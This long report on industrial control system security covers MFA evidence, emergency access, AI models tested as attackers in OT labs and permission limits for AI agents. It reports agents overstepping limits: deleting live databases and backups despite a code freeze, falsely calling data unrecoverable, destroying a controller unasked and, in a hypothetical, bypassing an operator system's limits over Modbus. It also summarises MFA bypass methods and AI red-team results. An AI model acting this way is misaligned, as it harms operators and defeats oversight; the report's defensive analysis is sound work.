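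*State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS survey of 330 professionals (Christopher, 2025), found that only 13 percent of organisations had fully implemented advanced remote-access controls, such as session recording or access tools designed for industrial equipment. About 22 percent had had an incident in the past year, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised external access. If everyone answered, that half is only about 36 organisations. The figure doesn't show how many of them had MFA, or whether the intruder used a password or a software flaw.

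Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) acknowledges that the survey's sponsors included a company that sells OT monitoring. People who answer a survey from a security training organisation probably work at places that take security more seriously than average, so the true figures for small waterworks could be a good deal worse.

Secomea's *Industrial Organizations Overestimate Remote Access Security, New Global Report Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 400 senior leaders in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. Only 43 percent said they had full audit trails of what suppliers did while connected. Secomea sells remote-access products that provide such trails, so it has an interest in reporting that companies lack them. Still, respondents had little reason to make their own companies look worse than they are, and the result is consistent with the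 low SANS figure for session recording.

### When a login gets in the way of an emergency

The best argument against strict logins is that a lockout can hurt someone. For example, if chlorine gas is leaking and the operator who normally runs the dosing system is injured, a colleague wearing a respirator might mistype a password several times and get locked out. A weak shared password would be better in that moment. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" in its guidance.

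Logins can fail more often during emergencies than at other times, because a single event, such as a power cut, can cause the emergency and also take down the login server. Suppose a plant needs ten urgent commands a year, and one login in 200 fails because of a lost card or a crashed server. If these failures are unrelated to emergencies, one will block an urgent command about once in twenty years. If one login in ten fails during emergencies, the plant can expect about one lockout a year.

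If an account locks after a few wrong passwords, an intruder who can reach the login page can also lock out the whole shift by entering wrong passwords on purpose. On a control-room screen, a delay that grows slightly after each wrong password is safer than locking the account.

One answer is to make the login quick. An operator can tap a badge on a reader in about a second, even with gloves on, and the log then records a name. But a badge alone is only one factor, and people lend badges or leave them in the reader. Adding a PIN partly fixes this but brings back some of the delay.

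Another option is to keep the display open to everyone at all times and have operators sign in individually only when they need to change something. That way, nobody loses sight of the alarms during a shift change. However, older operator software may not support this. The sign-in also has to expire after a few minutes, because if someone forgets to sign out, the next person will be acting under their name.

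When the login system itself is down, CISA recommends documented emergency procedures and, potentially, "break-glass" accounts that work only for a limited time and are strictly audited. At a waterworks, this might be a password in a sealed envelope in the control room. A broken seal shows that somebody has used the password, and staff then change it. The account has to work without the network, so its password must be stored locally, where an intruder might find it. The account should therefore accept logins only at the physical screen. Staff also need to practise using it so that they discover an outdated password before an emergency.

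Some commands should need no login. A worker who sees a leak should be able to press a stop button wired directly to the equipment, which an attacker could press only by being there. Letting any device send an emergency stop over the network without authentication is riskier, because CISA warns that attackers can turn safety functions against a plant. Some protocols include commands for taking over from the main computer or disabling other computers when something fails, and an attacker can send them when nothing has failed.

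These measures answer most of the objection, but the readers and software cost money, and someone has to keep the emergency account current for years even if it is never needed. A small utility with two operators may realistically manage only a stop button, a sealed password and MFA on the remote connection, but these would still be a large improvement on a default password open to the internet.

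### What an AI system inherits

When a plant connects an AI agent to such a network, these habits extend to the agent. Suppose the agent optimises chlorine dosing and uses the control room's shared login, because that was the quickest way to get it working. The log shows that "operator" raised the set point from 2.0 to 2.4 at 2:14 a.m. If all three people on shift deny making the change, investigators can't tell whether one of them has forgotten, the agent did it or an intruder used the same password. They wouldn't know whether to retrain a person, examine the agent's inputs or call the police.

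Giving the agent its own account on the operator system solves this only for commands that go through that system. If the agent's computer can also reach the controller over plain Modbus, the agent can send "write 50 to register 40", and the controller will set chlorine to 5.0 even if the operator system limits the agent to 2.5. Even without malicious intent, an agent that can write and run code might try the controller directly after the operator system rejects its request, as an engineer might when troubleshooting.

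Turning on signing wouldn't necessarily help. If the agent sends its commands through the control server, the server signs them with its own key, so the controller receives a validly signed command whether the request came from an operator or the agent. The server therefore has to enforce the agent's limit and record who made each request.

An agent that reads the plant's procedures to answer staff questions may find the emergency password if somebody has typed it into one of them. The password should be kept in a sealed envelope and out of any files the agent can search.

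However, most of the operators' reasons for weak logins don't apply to the agent. Gloves and shift changes don't affect how it logs in, and it can present a certificate with every command. If its certificate expires, the set point stays where it was and an operator takes over, which is acceptable as long as the process can run safely without the agent. So a plant that isn't ready to reject unsigned messages from its old controllers could still reject them from the agent from the first day.

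## How much multi-factor authentication stops in account records and attack tests

Reports of break-ins at plants can't show how often MFA works, because attacks that fail at the login rarely become public. Google and Microsoft can measure this better because they run login systems for huge numbers of accounts and record both failed and successful attempts. Their two main studies use records from 2018 and 2022, so the results are historical, and neither study covers industrial equipment.

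### Google's records of hijacking attempts

When a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from a new country, Google may ask for extra proof, which it calls a login challenge. Unlike MFA, a challenge appears only for risky-looking logins, but it often requires the same proof, such as a code or a tap on a phone. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) studied challenges that Google showed to hijackers between February and May 2018. Of these, 300,000 went to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting particular people. The table gives the share of challenges that the attacker did not pass.

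| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | Stopped both attempts |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Typing the account's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

Questions did badly against phishing because a phisher can ask for the answer along with the password on a fake login page. Phone prompts did better than text messages, probably because they show the location and type of the device being used to log in, so the owner can notice a suspicious attempt. Security keys stopped every phishing attack, but there were so few attacks that the margin of error is 28 percentage points. The better reason to trust keys is that they check the site's address, which the other methods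 don't.

The percentages slightly overstate how well the challenges work, because an attacker who gave up or tried to switch to another challenge counts as stopped, and some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked. The figures are also per challenge, and a determined attacker can try again. In the targeted attacks that succeeded, attackers faced between one and nine challenges. If a text-message code stops 76 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with three tries gets in 56 percent of the time.

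Challenges also stopped legitimate users. Google (2019) reported that 38 percent of users in one experiment didn't have their phone with them when challenged. People who had turned on two-factor login were better prepared, but even they passed only 67 percent of security-key challenges and 82 percent of text-message ones. Almost everyone who tried the key succeeded, so the rest had presumably given up or switched to another method. More than 97 percent of users got into their accounts within a short time. That delay is acceptable for email but may be too long for an operator responding to a chlorine leak.

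### Microsoft's comparison of accounts with and without MFA

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied workplace accounts in Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organisations, between April and September 2022. Because many victims never report a takeover, specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and confirmed which ones attackers had taken over. The team then estimated what fraction of all takeovers the reviewers had caught and scaled up the counts, a method epidemiologists use to estimate the number of drug users.

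| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated takeovers among all accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts taken over | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

About 0.0079 percent of accounts with MFA were compromised, compared with 1.0071 percent of accounts without it, a reduction in risk of about 99.2 percent. Meyer and colleagues also report that more than 99.99 percent of accounts with MFA stayed safe, but that figure is less impressive than it sounds because 98.99 percent of accounts without MFA also stayed safe.

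The 99.2 percent figure depends heavily on how confirmed takeovers are scaled up. Each one counts as about 39 in the group with MFA and about 466 in the group without it. The paper doesn't explain this twelve-fold difference. It may be real, for example if reviewers were more likely to look at accounts on which Microsoft had automatically issued an MFA challenge. But if both groups had been scaled equally, the same counts would have given a reduction of about 91 percent. The study is good evidence that MFA prevents most account takeovers, but weaker evidence for the exact percentage.

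A second test in the same paper avoids this problem. It covered 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords over the 30 days before anyone discovered the leak. During that time, attackers tried the leaked password on 7,861 accounts that had MFA. MFA stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks, which leaves roughly 113 successful ones. The failure rate was 1.66 percent for text messages, 0.99 percent for codes from Microsoft's authenticator app and 0.97 percent for the app's notifications. The results by type don't include hardware keys.

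The leaked-password result is probably more useful to a plant than the headline figure, because these attackers already had the password and the second factor was the main obstacle left. In the earlier arithmetic, the risk depended on how often an attacker with one factor also gets the other, which happened here in 1.44 percent of cases.

### Why a plant may get less protection

Employers decide whether to require MFA on workplace accounts, and those that do are probably more careful about passwords and old accounts as well. If that extra care alone would have lowered their takeover rate from about 1 percent to 0.25 percent, then MFA cut it from 0.25 to 0.0079 percent, a reduction of about 97 percent. This difference between employers could therefore make the share of takeovers that MFA fails to stop look like a quarter of what it really is, but it can't plausibly explain most of the benefit.

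The type of attacker matters more. An attacker trying leaked passwords on thousands of cloud accounts can move on when a login asks for a code, but one who wants to get into a particular waterworks will keep trying and needs only one account. If that attacker has the passwords of 20 staff and each second factor fails independently 1.44 percent of the time, they have a 25 percent chance of getting into at least one account. At the 10 percent failure rate that Google found for phone prompts in targeted attacks, the chance is 88 percent.

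Google and Microsoft also watch for suspicious logins to their cloud accounts and patch the servers themselves. A plant's remote-access gateway may have nobody watching it and may go months without a patch, as some of the Polish gateways did. Both studies count only account takeovers, so they do not include intruders who came in through a software flaw or on a contractor's infected laptop.

These attacks took place before AI systems could do much of an attacker's work. If relayed logins have become easier and more common since 2022, codes and prompts will now stop a smaller share of attacks than the figures suggest. Hardware keys should be less affected, because their protection doesn't depend on how convincing the fake page is or how many people the attacker can contact.

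### How attackers get past MFA

Phishing-resistant authentication stops attacks that need the victim to hand over a code or approve a prompt. It does much less when the attacker strikes after the login, gets plant staff to change the login, or bypasses it.

| Method | What the attacker does | Does phishing-resistant authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relayed login | Passes a victim's password and code from a fake site to the real one | Yes |
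| Repeated push prompts | Sends requests until the victim approves one | Yes, if the plant turns prompts off |
| Phone-number takeover | Tricks a phone company into handing over the victim's number | Yes, if the plant turns text codes off |
| Stolen session token | Copies the string that keeps a browser logged in | Only if the theft depends on a fake login page |
| Help-desk reset | Poses as a user who has lost a phone or key | No |
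| Weaker backup method | Chooses a code or question instead of the key | No, unless the plant removes the backup |
| Flaw in the login server | Gets in without logging in | No |

A stolen session token works even if the engineer logged in with a hardware key. Ending sessions after 30 minutes limits how long a thief can use the token, but the engineer then has to log in 16 times in an eight-hour shift. Requiring the engineer to authenticate again only before dangerous commands, known as step-up authentication, may be more practical.

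In a help-desk reset, the attacker calls the plant or its IT contractor, claims to be an engineer who has lost a security key, and asks to register a new one. If the help desk checks identity only by asking questions, anyone who knows the answers can register a key. In Google's records, asking for a phone number stopped only 26 percent of phishers, and asking for the last login location stopped only 10 percent. A waterworks with 60 staff can require them to collect new keys in person. This is harder for a supplier whose technicians work in several countries, but a manager who knows the technician could confirm the request on a video call. Video calls are less reliable for this than they used to be, since AI can now imitate faces and voices.

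Backup methods let people sign in when they have lost a key or phone. But if a plant gives its engineers hardware keys and still accepts text codes, an attacker can target the codes instead. To prevent this, Google chose the strongest challenge that the account's owner should be able to pass, and did not let anyone who failed it switch to a weaker class. A genuine user may therefore stay locked out until they get back to a familiar device or network. A plant can reduce that risk by keeping a second key for each engineer in a safe on site.

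### AI attackers in an industrial lab

In October 2026 Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cyber security services, reported a test of AI models as attackers. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated lab in Virginia that stood in for a manufacturing plant. The lab had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a supervisory system, a motor drive and a robotic arm, on a network divided into layered zones like those of a working factory. Booz Allen gave the models the ranges of network addresses to work in, but no engineering documents or guidance on OT.

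The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. The test rules required them to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the test doesn't show AI moving equipment entirely unsupervised. But a real attacker would have no reason to keep that requirement.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the fastest run took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised perimeter to the industrial control network. A plant would normally ask remote users for a second factor at the perimeter, so this time measures how fast a model can move once that defence has failed. It doesn't show how long a gateway with MFA would have kept the model out.

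The lab's controls included firewalls, separate network segments and security software on computers. According to Pogorelec, these controls slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often switched methods or found another route. The models usually used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. Unique passwords would have removed some of the easiest steps, but measuring the effect would require a second run with the passwords changed. Changing passwords would have made no difference on devices that accepted commands without a login.

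A model found that one gateway in a plant's supervisory system was already logged in to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to all 14 without logging in to them. Adding MFA to the controllers would not have closed those sessions, so the plant would have needed to protect the gateway and limit which commands it could pass on.

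Pogorelec reports two events that give some support for limits in the equipment. A controller initially rejected an instruction to stop, and in one run a motor would not start remotely because of a setting on the equipment. These are single events, and the models eventually reached all their objectives, but they are rare examples of a device blocking an AI attacker's command after the attacker had got through the network.

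Eight successes out of eight is also a small sample. The scenarios weren't a random selection of attacks, but even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70 percent. A company that sells defences has an interest in showing that attackers are getting better. But the test is stronger evidence than a written exam, because it used real controllers and the models carried out the attacks instead of only describing them.

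*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and had them make 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered to be at the frontier succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent, and the best US open-weight model succeeded in 5.2 percent. Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can check the ranking. The models also planned attacks without having to get past a real login, so the test can't show what MFA would have stopped.

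Sabin's article also points out that a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment, because some of it reacts badly to unexpected traffic. An intruder's failed attempts usually do little harm on an office network, but on a plant network one of them might crash a controller. This adds to the case for MFA at the outer boundary.

Attackers are already using AI against real organisations, but with less success so far against plants. In May 2026 Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. Pogorelec writes that the AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible way into operational technology (OT). Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. The AI mainly reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed, and it didn't invent any new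 method of attack.

### An attack that needed no login

Forescout, a company that sells security for connected devices, tested a different kind of attack in 2026. Its researchers already had a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for one model of controller. They asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. An attacker can trigger the flaw before the controller checks a username or password, so the attack needed no credentials, but it did need a network connection to a file-transfer service on the controller.

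Claude succeeded only with a great deal of help from the researchers, who steered it away from dead ends, corrected false leads and supplied technical details when it got stuck. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of working time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Cybersecurity Dive notes that significant hurdles remain before anyone could repeat the test without human guidance.

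The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack to give them longer-term remote control of the device. One of its attempts permanently destroyed the controller, which nobody had asked for. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have counted this as a failure, but for the plant, a destroyed controller could be worse than a hidden intruder. Forescout concludes that an authorised agent making a mistake on physical equipment is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack it.

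Booz Allen describes an attack in minutes and Forescout describes more than eight hours of closely supervised work, but the tasks were very different. Default passwords and open protocols gave Booz Allen's models easy ways to operate many devices. Forescout's researchers were adapting low-level code for a closed device, with no source code and no tool for watching the program run inside it. They also used older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so their test probably understates what an attacker could do with the newest ones.

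### When the attacker has to log in

MFA protects a plant only where an attacker has to log in. It doesn't stop an attacker who uses a software flaw to bypass the login, or who sends commands to a controller that accepts them from anyone who can reach it. In the Forescout test, a stronger password or a hardware key would not have protected the controller, because the attack finished before the login step.

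However, the same plant can have both kinds of point on one route. If a remote attacker can reach the vulnerable controller only through a gateway with MFA, the hardware key protects the controller indirectly, even though the controller's own login is useless. If the controller is directly on the internet, the key doesn't protect it. Forescout therefore recommends turning off services such as file transfer where possible, and replacing shared credentials and wide-open VPN access with a managed connection that gives each user only the access they need.

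A login gateway can have flaws, and AI may make them easier to exploit. According to Forescout, Google described in May 2026 what it believed was the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Medairy and Turner (2026) warn in the Booz Allen article *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* that attacks now take minutes, while a typical firm might need 10 to 14 days to patch. Easier exploitation therefore strengthens the case for putting the login at the boundary, on equipment that staff can patch quickly.

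The share of attacks on industrial equipment that depend on a login is hard to estimate. BetaNews' *Industrial routers on the front line of attacks* describes a 90-day experiment in which Forescout set up decoy industrial devices and recorded the requests attackers sent to them. Of these requests, 72 percent were attempts to guess a login and 24 percent were web attacks, mainly attempts to exploit flaws or download malware.

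The 72 percent is a share of requests, not attackers. Guessing a password can take hundreds of requests, while exploiting a flaw may take only a few. If each guesser sent 100 requests and each web attacker sent 5, guessers would make up about 13 percent of the two groups combined. Most of this traffic was also automated and indiscriminate, so it is weak evidence about attackers who target a particular plant.

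A rough formula shows how much these shares matter:

overall reduction = s × e × (1 − w)

Here s is the share of would-be break-ins that depend on a login, e is the share of those that MFA stops, and w is the share of stopped attackers who then get in another way. If s is 0.7, e is 0.99 and no stopped attacker gets in another way, MFA prevents 69 percent of break-ins. If 30 percent of them do, it prevents 49 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how MFA could stop 99 percent of login attacks on cloud accounts and prevent only about half of break-ins at a plant.

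AI may make attackers more likely to try another route when MFA blocks them. A human attacker has to decide whether finding one is worth another day of work, and many will pick an easier target. The models in Booz Allen's lab changed methods within a single run. So a plant gets the most from MFA if it also closes the other routes by disconnecting controllers from the internet, patching its gateways and changing its default passwords.

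## What happens when AI agents work under permission limits

MFA does little to restrain an AI agent that already has valid access, and plants don't seem to have published figures on how well permissions do so. The most detailed record comes from Microsoft's cloud network, which spans hundreds of data centres. One wrong setting there can grow into a regional outage. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes eight months in which more than 20 agents helped run the network under fine-grained limits.

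### How Microsoft limited its agents

Microsoft's staff log in with MFA, and the agents have no authority of their own. Each request carries a joint identity made up of a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's machine identity, and details such as the incident the agent is working on. The system permits only what all of these allow, the same overlap rule as in the chlorine example.

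A request then goes through five layers of checks, and any layer can refuse it.

| Layer | Microsoft's example | A possible waterworks equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The sender must belong to an approved group | Only registered agents may use the control network |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the service that passes commands to devices | The agent may use the trend viewer but not the controller programming tool |
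| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration | It may read a set point but not write one |
| Parameter value | It may not name an environment that starts with "prod", meaning a live system | It may name filters 1 to 4 but not the chlorine line |
| Circumstances | Only during an active incident, and on at most 10 devices | Only while a work order is open, and on one pump at a time |

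The agents could not directly change the core platform or the network devices. If an agent concluded that a device needed a change, it passed the job to a playbook, a workflow that engineers had written, reviewed and tested and that always runs the same steps in the same order. Microsoft had more than 60 playbooks. Configuration changes also needed extra access, which lasted at most eight hours and which agents could use only through a playbook. The riskiest changes to live systems needed approval from several people, and agents could not start that process.

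In the fourth month, Microsoft switched to having each team that owns a tool write the tool's access rules, and the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. The shorter wait probably also helps security, because people who expect to wait a week for a permission tend to ask for a broad one.

Over the eight months, Malik and colleagues counted no unauthorised writes. The system detected 47 attempts to exceed a permission and blocked them all. It wrongly refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations, which would have been one or two a day, since the agents carried out about 450 operations daily. A check took 3.2 milliseconds on average, which is negligible for a set-point change but longer than the 3 milliseconds allowed in total for some substation protection messages.

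### What the zero does and doesn't show

The agents had no permission to write to core systems or devices, so the zero there partly follows from the design. It does show that the checks worked as configured over eight months of real use, which is useful because access rules often contain mistakes. We can't infer from it how the agents would have behaved with write access. The zero is more informative for monitoring data and for corporate and software-development systems, where the agents could write, but the paper doesn't report how many writes they made.

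The count also leaves out writes that were authorised but wrong. Suppose an agent reads a misleading incident report and runs a sound restart playbook on a healthy device. The playbook has permission to restart devices, so the system records an authorised write. The playbook is a confused deputy, and the damage depends on whether it checks the device's condition before restarting it. Staff or agents started playbooks 1,474 times in the measurement period, but the paper doesn't report how many of those runs were mistaken.

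The 47 blocked attempts are hard to interpret. If the system detects attempts by refusing them, every attempt it detects will be a blocked one, and a successful attempt would look like ordinary work. Even if the 47 were a random sample of all attempts, blocking all of them would be compatible with the system failing to block up to about 6 percent of attempts. Some of the 47 may not have been attacks. Malik and colleagues say agents regularly try to use tools outside their scope because the model wrongly treats them as available, which is a good reason to refuse by default.

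Microsoft staff designed, ran and evaluated the system, and the paper doesn't describe an outside team trying to break it. Faults in a data-centre network are also easier to recover from than faults in a chemical process, because engineers can often reroute traffic while they repair a router.

Malik and colleagues acknowledge several limits, including that the joint identity requires the delegating person to have an active session, so an agent may be unable to respond to an incident after hours. A waterworks with a night shift could have the operator on duty delegate the task, but at an unstaffed pumping station, someone would be tempted to leave a session open all night, and an intruder who gained access to it could use it too.

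Their value checks also work by matching text patterns. A pattern can block every name that starts with "prod", but it can't detect that a machine called "test-7" is now carrying live traffic. The system also doesn't fully solve the problem of one agent acting on another's output, and it relies on each tool's owners knowing enough about security to write good rules. Microsoft connected more than 30 tools, each with a team responsible for it, whereas a waterworks with two operators would have to buy the rules from a supplier.

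### Ready-made frameworks leave the limits to the developer

Microsoft built its own authorisation system, but a plant's supplier is more likely to start from a ready-made framework for building agents. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three such frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. They asked whether an agent completely controlled by an attacker could exceed the authority it had been given.

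The three frameworks had no built-in limits of this kind, so an agent's out-of-scope tool calls ran unless the developer had added a check. The Model Context Protocol did somewhat better, because its tokens can be short-lived and work only on the server they were issued for. But it doesn't require authority to shrink when one agent hands work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine identity and delegation standards against eight requirements, and none met all eight. By their reading, none fully provides quick cancellation of access or a complete audit trail, both of which a plant would want after an unwanted command.

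The evidence is thinner than the paper's label, "empirical gap analysis", suggests. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills the gap. The main finding is still probably right, because the frameworks don't claim to be authorisation systems and a separate audit cited in the paper reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

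They also built a small authorisation service to show that the gap can be closed. In simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked helper agent could reach all 8,100 if it held the main agent's credential, but only 1.5 on average if the service issued it a narrower one. Like Microsoft's zero, this result follows largely from the design, but it is still a useful measure of how much protection a developer loses by passing one broad credential from agent to agent. The service failed when an attacker could present both the stolen token and the victim's machine identity, so the plant would have to protect those identities separately.

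### Accidents by agents with valid access

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent wiped records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, then told Lemkin that he could not recover them, although he later did.

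The agent's development work used the same database as the live site, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit then separated the development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads a copy instead, so a permission now blocks changes that warnings had failed to prevent. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because if it deletes a column in the development database, publishing the app applies that change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

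Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested whether the shared database was the cause. They rebuilt the situation offline with a code freeze, a bug to fix, and a set of software tests that recreated a table in the live database. A second version differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. The rebuild can't show exactly what Replit's agent did, because Wang and colleagues had no access to the company's logs, but it shows that newer models still make this mistake when their access allows it.

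They did the same for 96 incidents, and five current models repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with at most 1 percent when the hazard was absent. Repeating a rule to the agent did not prevent most of the harm. A warning that named the specific hazard and its consequence worked much better, reducing the harm to 2 percent of sessions for one model. However, anyone who knows enough to write "these tests erase the live database" could usually move the live credentials out of the agent's reach, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

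In December 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an interruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The newspaper's account, summarised in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, came from four unnamed people. They said the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let the agent resolve a problem without intervention. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

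Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had asked about it, and that a person or any other tool with the same role could have caused it. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second event.

The two accounts are compatible. The interruption required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose to delete. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented it, whether a person or an agent was working. But an engineer with the same role might have looked for a smaller repair first, so an agent can make an existing access mistake more damaging. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

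An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, shows how little time there may be to stop an agent. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it used a token with full rights to delete the live database and its backups with a single command. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The backups were lost because the same token could delete them, so a plant should keep the backups of its controller programs where no agent's account can change them.

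MFA would not have prevented any of these accidents. Two catalogues differ on how many harmful incidents involve no attacker. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents with real harm, or 86 percent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers 487 events. Among those in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, 34 of 81, or 42 percent, had no attacker. The gap is probably due in part to Wang and colleagues excluding agents whose owners meant to do harm. Both catalogues depend on what companies and journalists publish, so neither can be used to estimate how often agents fail.

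The same mistake could happen in a plant. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test a new pump program on a spare controller, but the project file still contains the address of the controller running the pump. Every login is valid and the agent does what it was told. But if the agent's computer can reach only the spare controller, the connection fails with an error message and the pump keeps running.

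### No documented case in a working plant

No public account seems to describe an AI agent with authorised access damaging equipment in a working plant. Wang and colleagues studied ten settings, none of them industrial. Kumar and colleagues list 44 events involving machines that act physically on their own. Of these, 43 caused real harm, but none of the machines used generative AI.

The nearest case is the controller that Claude destroyed in Forescout's laboratory, where the researchers were attacking the device on purpose. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) also records this case. OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes damage to batteries, generators and cooling units, but the uneven electricity demand of AI computing caused it. No agent sent a command, so there was none for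 a permission check to block.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test environment joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, with no person directing them. OT-ISAC's *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), a bulletin for industrial operators, found no confirmed effect on control systems.

The absence of reported accidents is only weakly reassuring. Few plants appear to give language-model agents write access, and a plant that had an accident might not publish it or even recognise it, as nearly happened at the smaller Polish heat and power plant. Even if 20 plants had each run such an agent for a year without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 14 percent a year.

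### How much write access should an agent have?

Some engineers would let agents only read data and make recommendations. The best argument for this is that nobody can test an agent the way engineers test a control program, because it may act differently on identical inputs. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares letting agents handle computer outages to using them for control-system automation, and argues that agents are the most complex software systems people have ever built. In a plant, agents would actually be automating a control system. A read-only rule is also unusually easy to enforce, since a plant can install a link that physically carries data in one direction only, so the old controllers don't have to check anything.

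When an agent can only make recommendations, a person has to carry out each one. Google's data-centre operators found this too much work. If such an agent detects a failing pump at 3 a.m., it can only alert someone.

Microsoft's approach, in which agents act only through fixed workflows, keeps most of the speed. It also makes testing manageable. If 60 workflows can each run on 10 devices, engineers have 600 combinations to check. An agent that can write any of 1,000 values to any of 400 set points has 400,000 possible commands, before counting sequences of commands. At a waterworks, a workflow for cleaning filter 2 could first confirm that the other filters can carry the load, then close the inlet, and only then reverse the flow. An attacker who fooled the agent could trigger a cleaning at a bad time but could not skip a step.

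This works only if the workflows are narrow. A workflow that sets chlorine to whatever number the agent supplies gives the agent the same control as ordinary write access. Fixed workflows also can't handle unforeseen problems, so a person still has to.

Others would let an agent's autonomy grow as it builds a record. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system for cloud networks in which an agent starts by giving advice, then acts with prior approval, then with review afterwards, and eventually alone on approved kinds of incident. At the highest level, it can also revise its own procedures. Promotion depends on measures such as how often the agent's repairs succeed and how often people overrule it. If failures on one kind of incident rise above a threshold, the system automatically lowers the agent's level for that kind.

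Malik reports that the system resolved more than 90 percent of well-understood failures without a person, in minutes instead of hours. It made an unnecessary repair in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and none of those repairs affected customers. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so it is hard to tell how long a record these figures represent. But they support the best argument for this position: slow human responses cause harm too, and a permanent ban would remain even if evidence showed that an agent was reliable. Boris Tane, whose argument Hochstein discusses, wants agents to respond first to software failures and call a person only when they get stuck, and he has founded a company on this idea. Even after losing its database, SaaStr recommended that agents start with minimal permissions and earn more.

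A convincing safety record can take a long time to build. To be 95 percent confident that an agent causes a serious failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions, a plant needs about 30,000 actions without a serious failure. An agent that adjusts cooling every five minutes reaches that number in 104 days, while one that acts once a day needs 82 years. The record also applies only to conditions like those in which it was built, so a year of operating with clear water is little evidence of how the agent will handle the first big storm. It may not apply to a new version of the model either.

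Malik's system also requires every action to be reversible, which rules out much of what a plant does. Malik is also the lead author of the access-control paper, under which agents may not start the riskiest changes, however good their record is. So even at Microsoft, an agent with a good record gets more freedom only with some commands.

A plant could likewise choose a different rule for each kind of command. Small set-point changes are frequent and staff can usually reverse them, so the plant could let an agent with a good record make them alone, within fixed limits. Filter cleaning suits a tested workflow. The agent should have read-only access to controller programs, because mistakes there are rare but serious, and it would take decades to build a record long enough to show that the agent is reliable.

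## Whether human approval catches a bad command

Some commands are too risky for an agent to send alone and too varied for a fixed workflow, so a plant may have a person approve each one. Engineers know how to tie an approval to one exact command, but getting the person to notice a bad command is much harder.

### Tying an approval to one command

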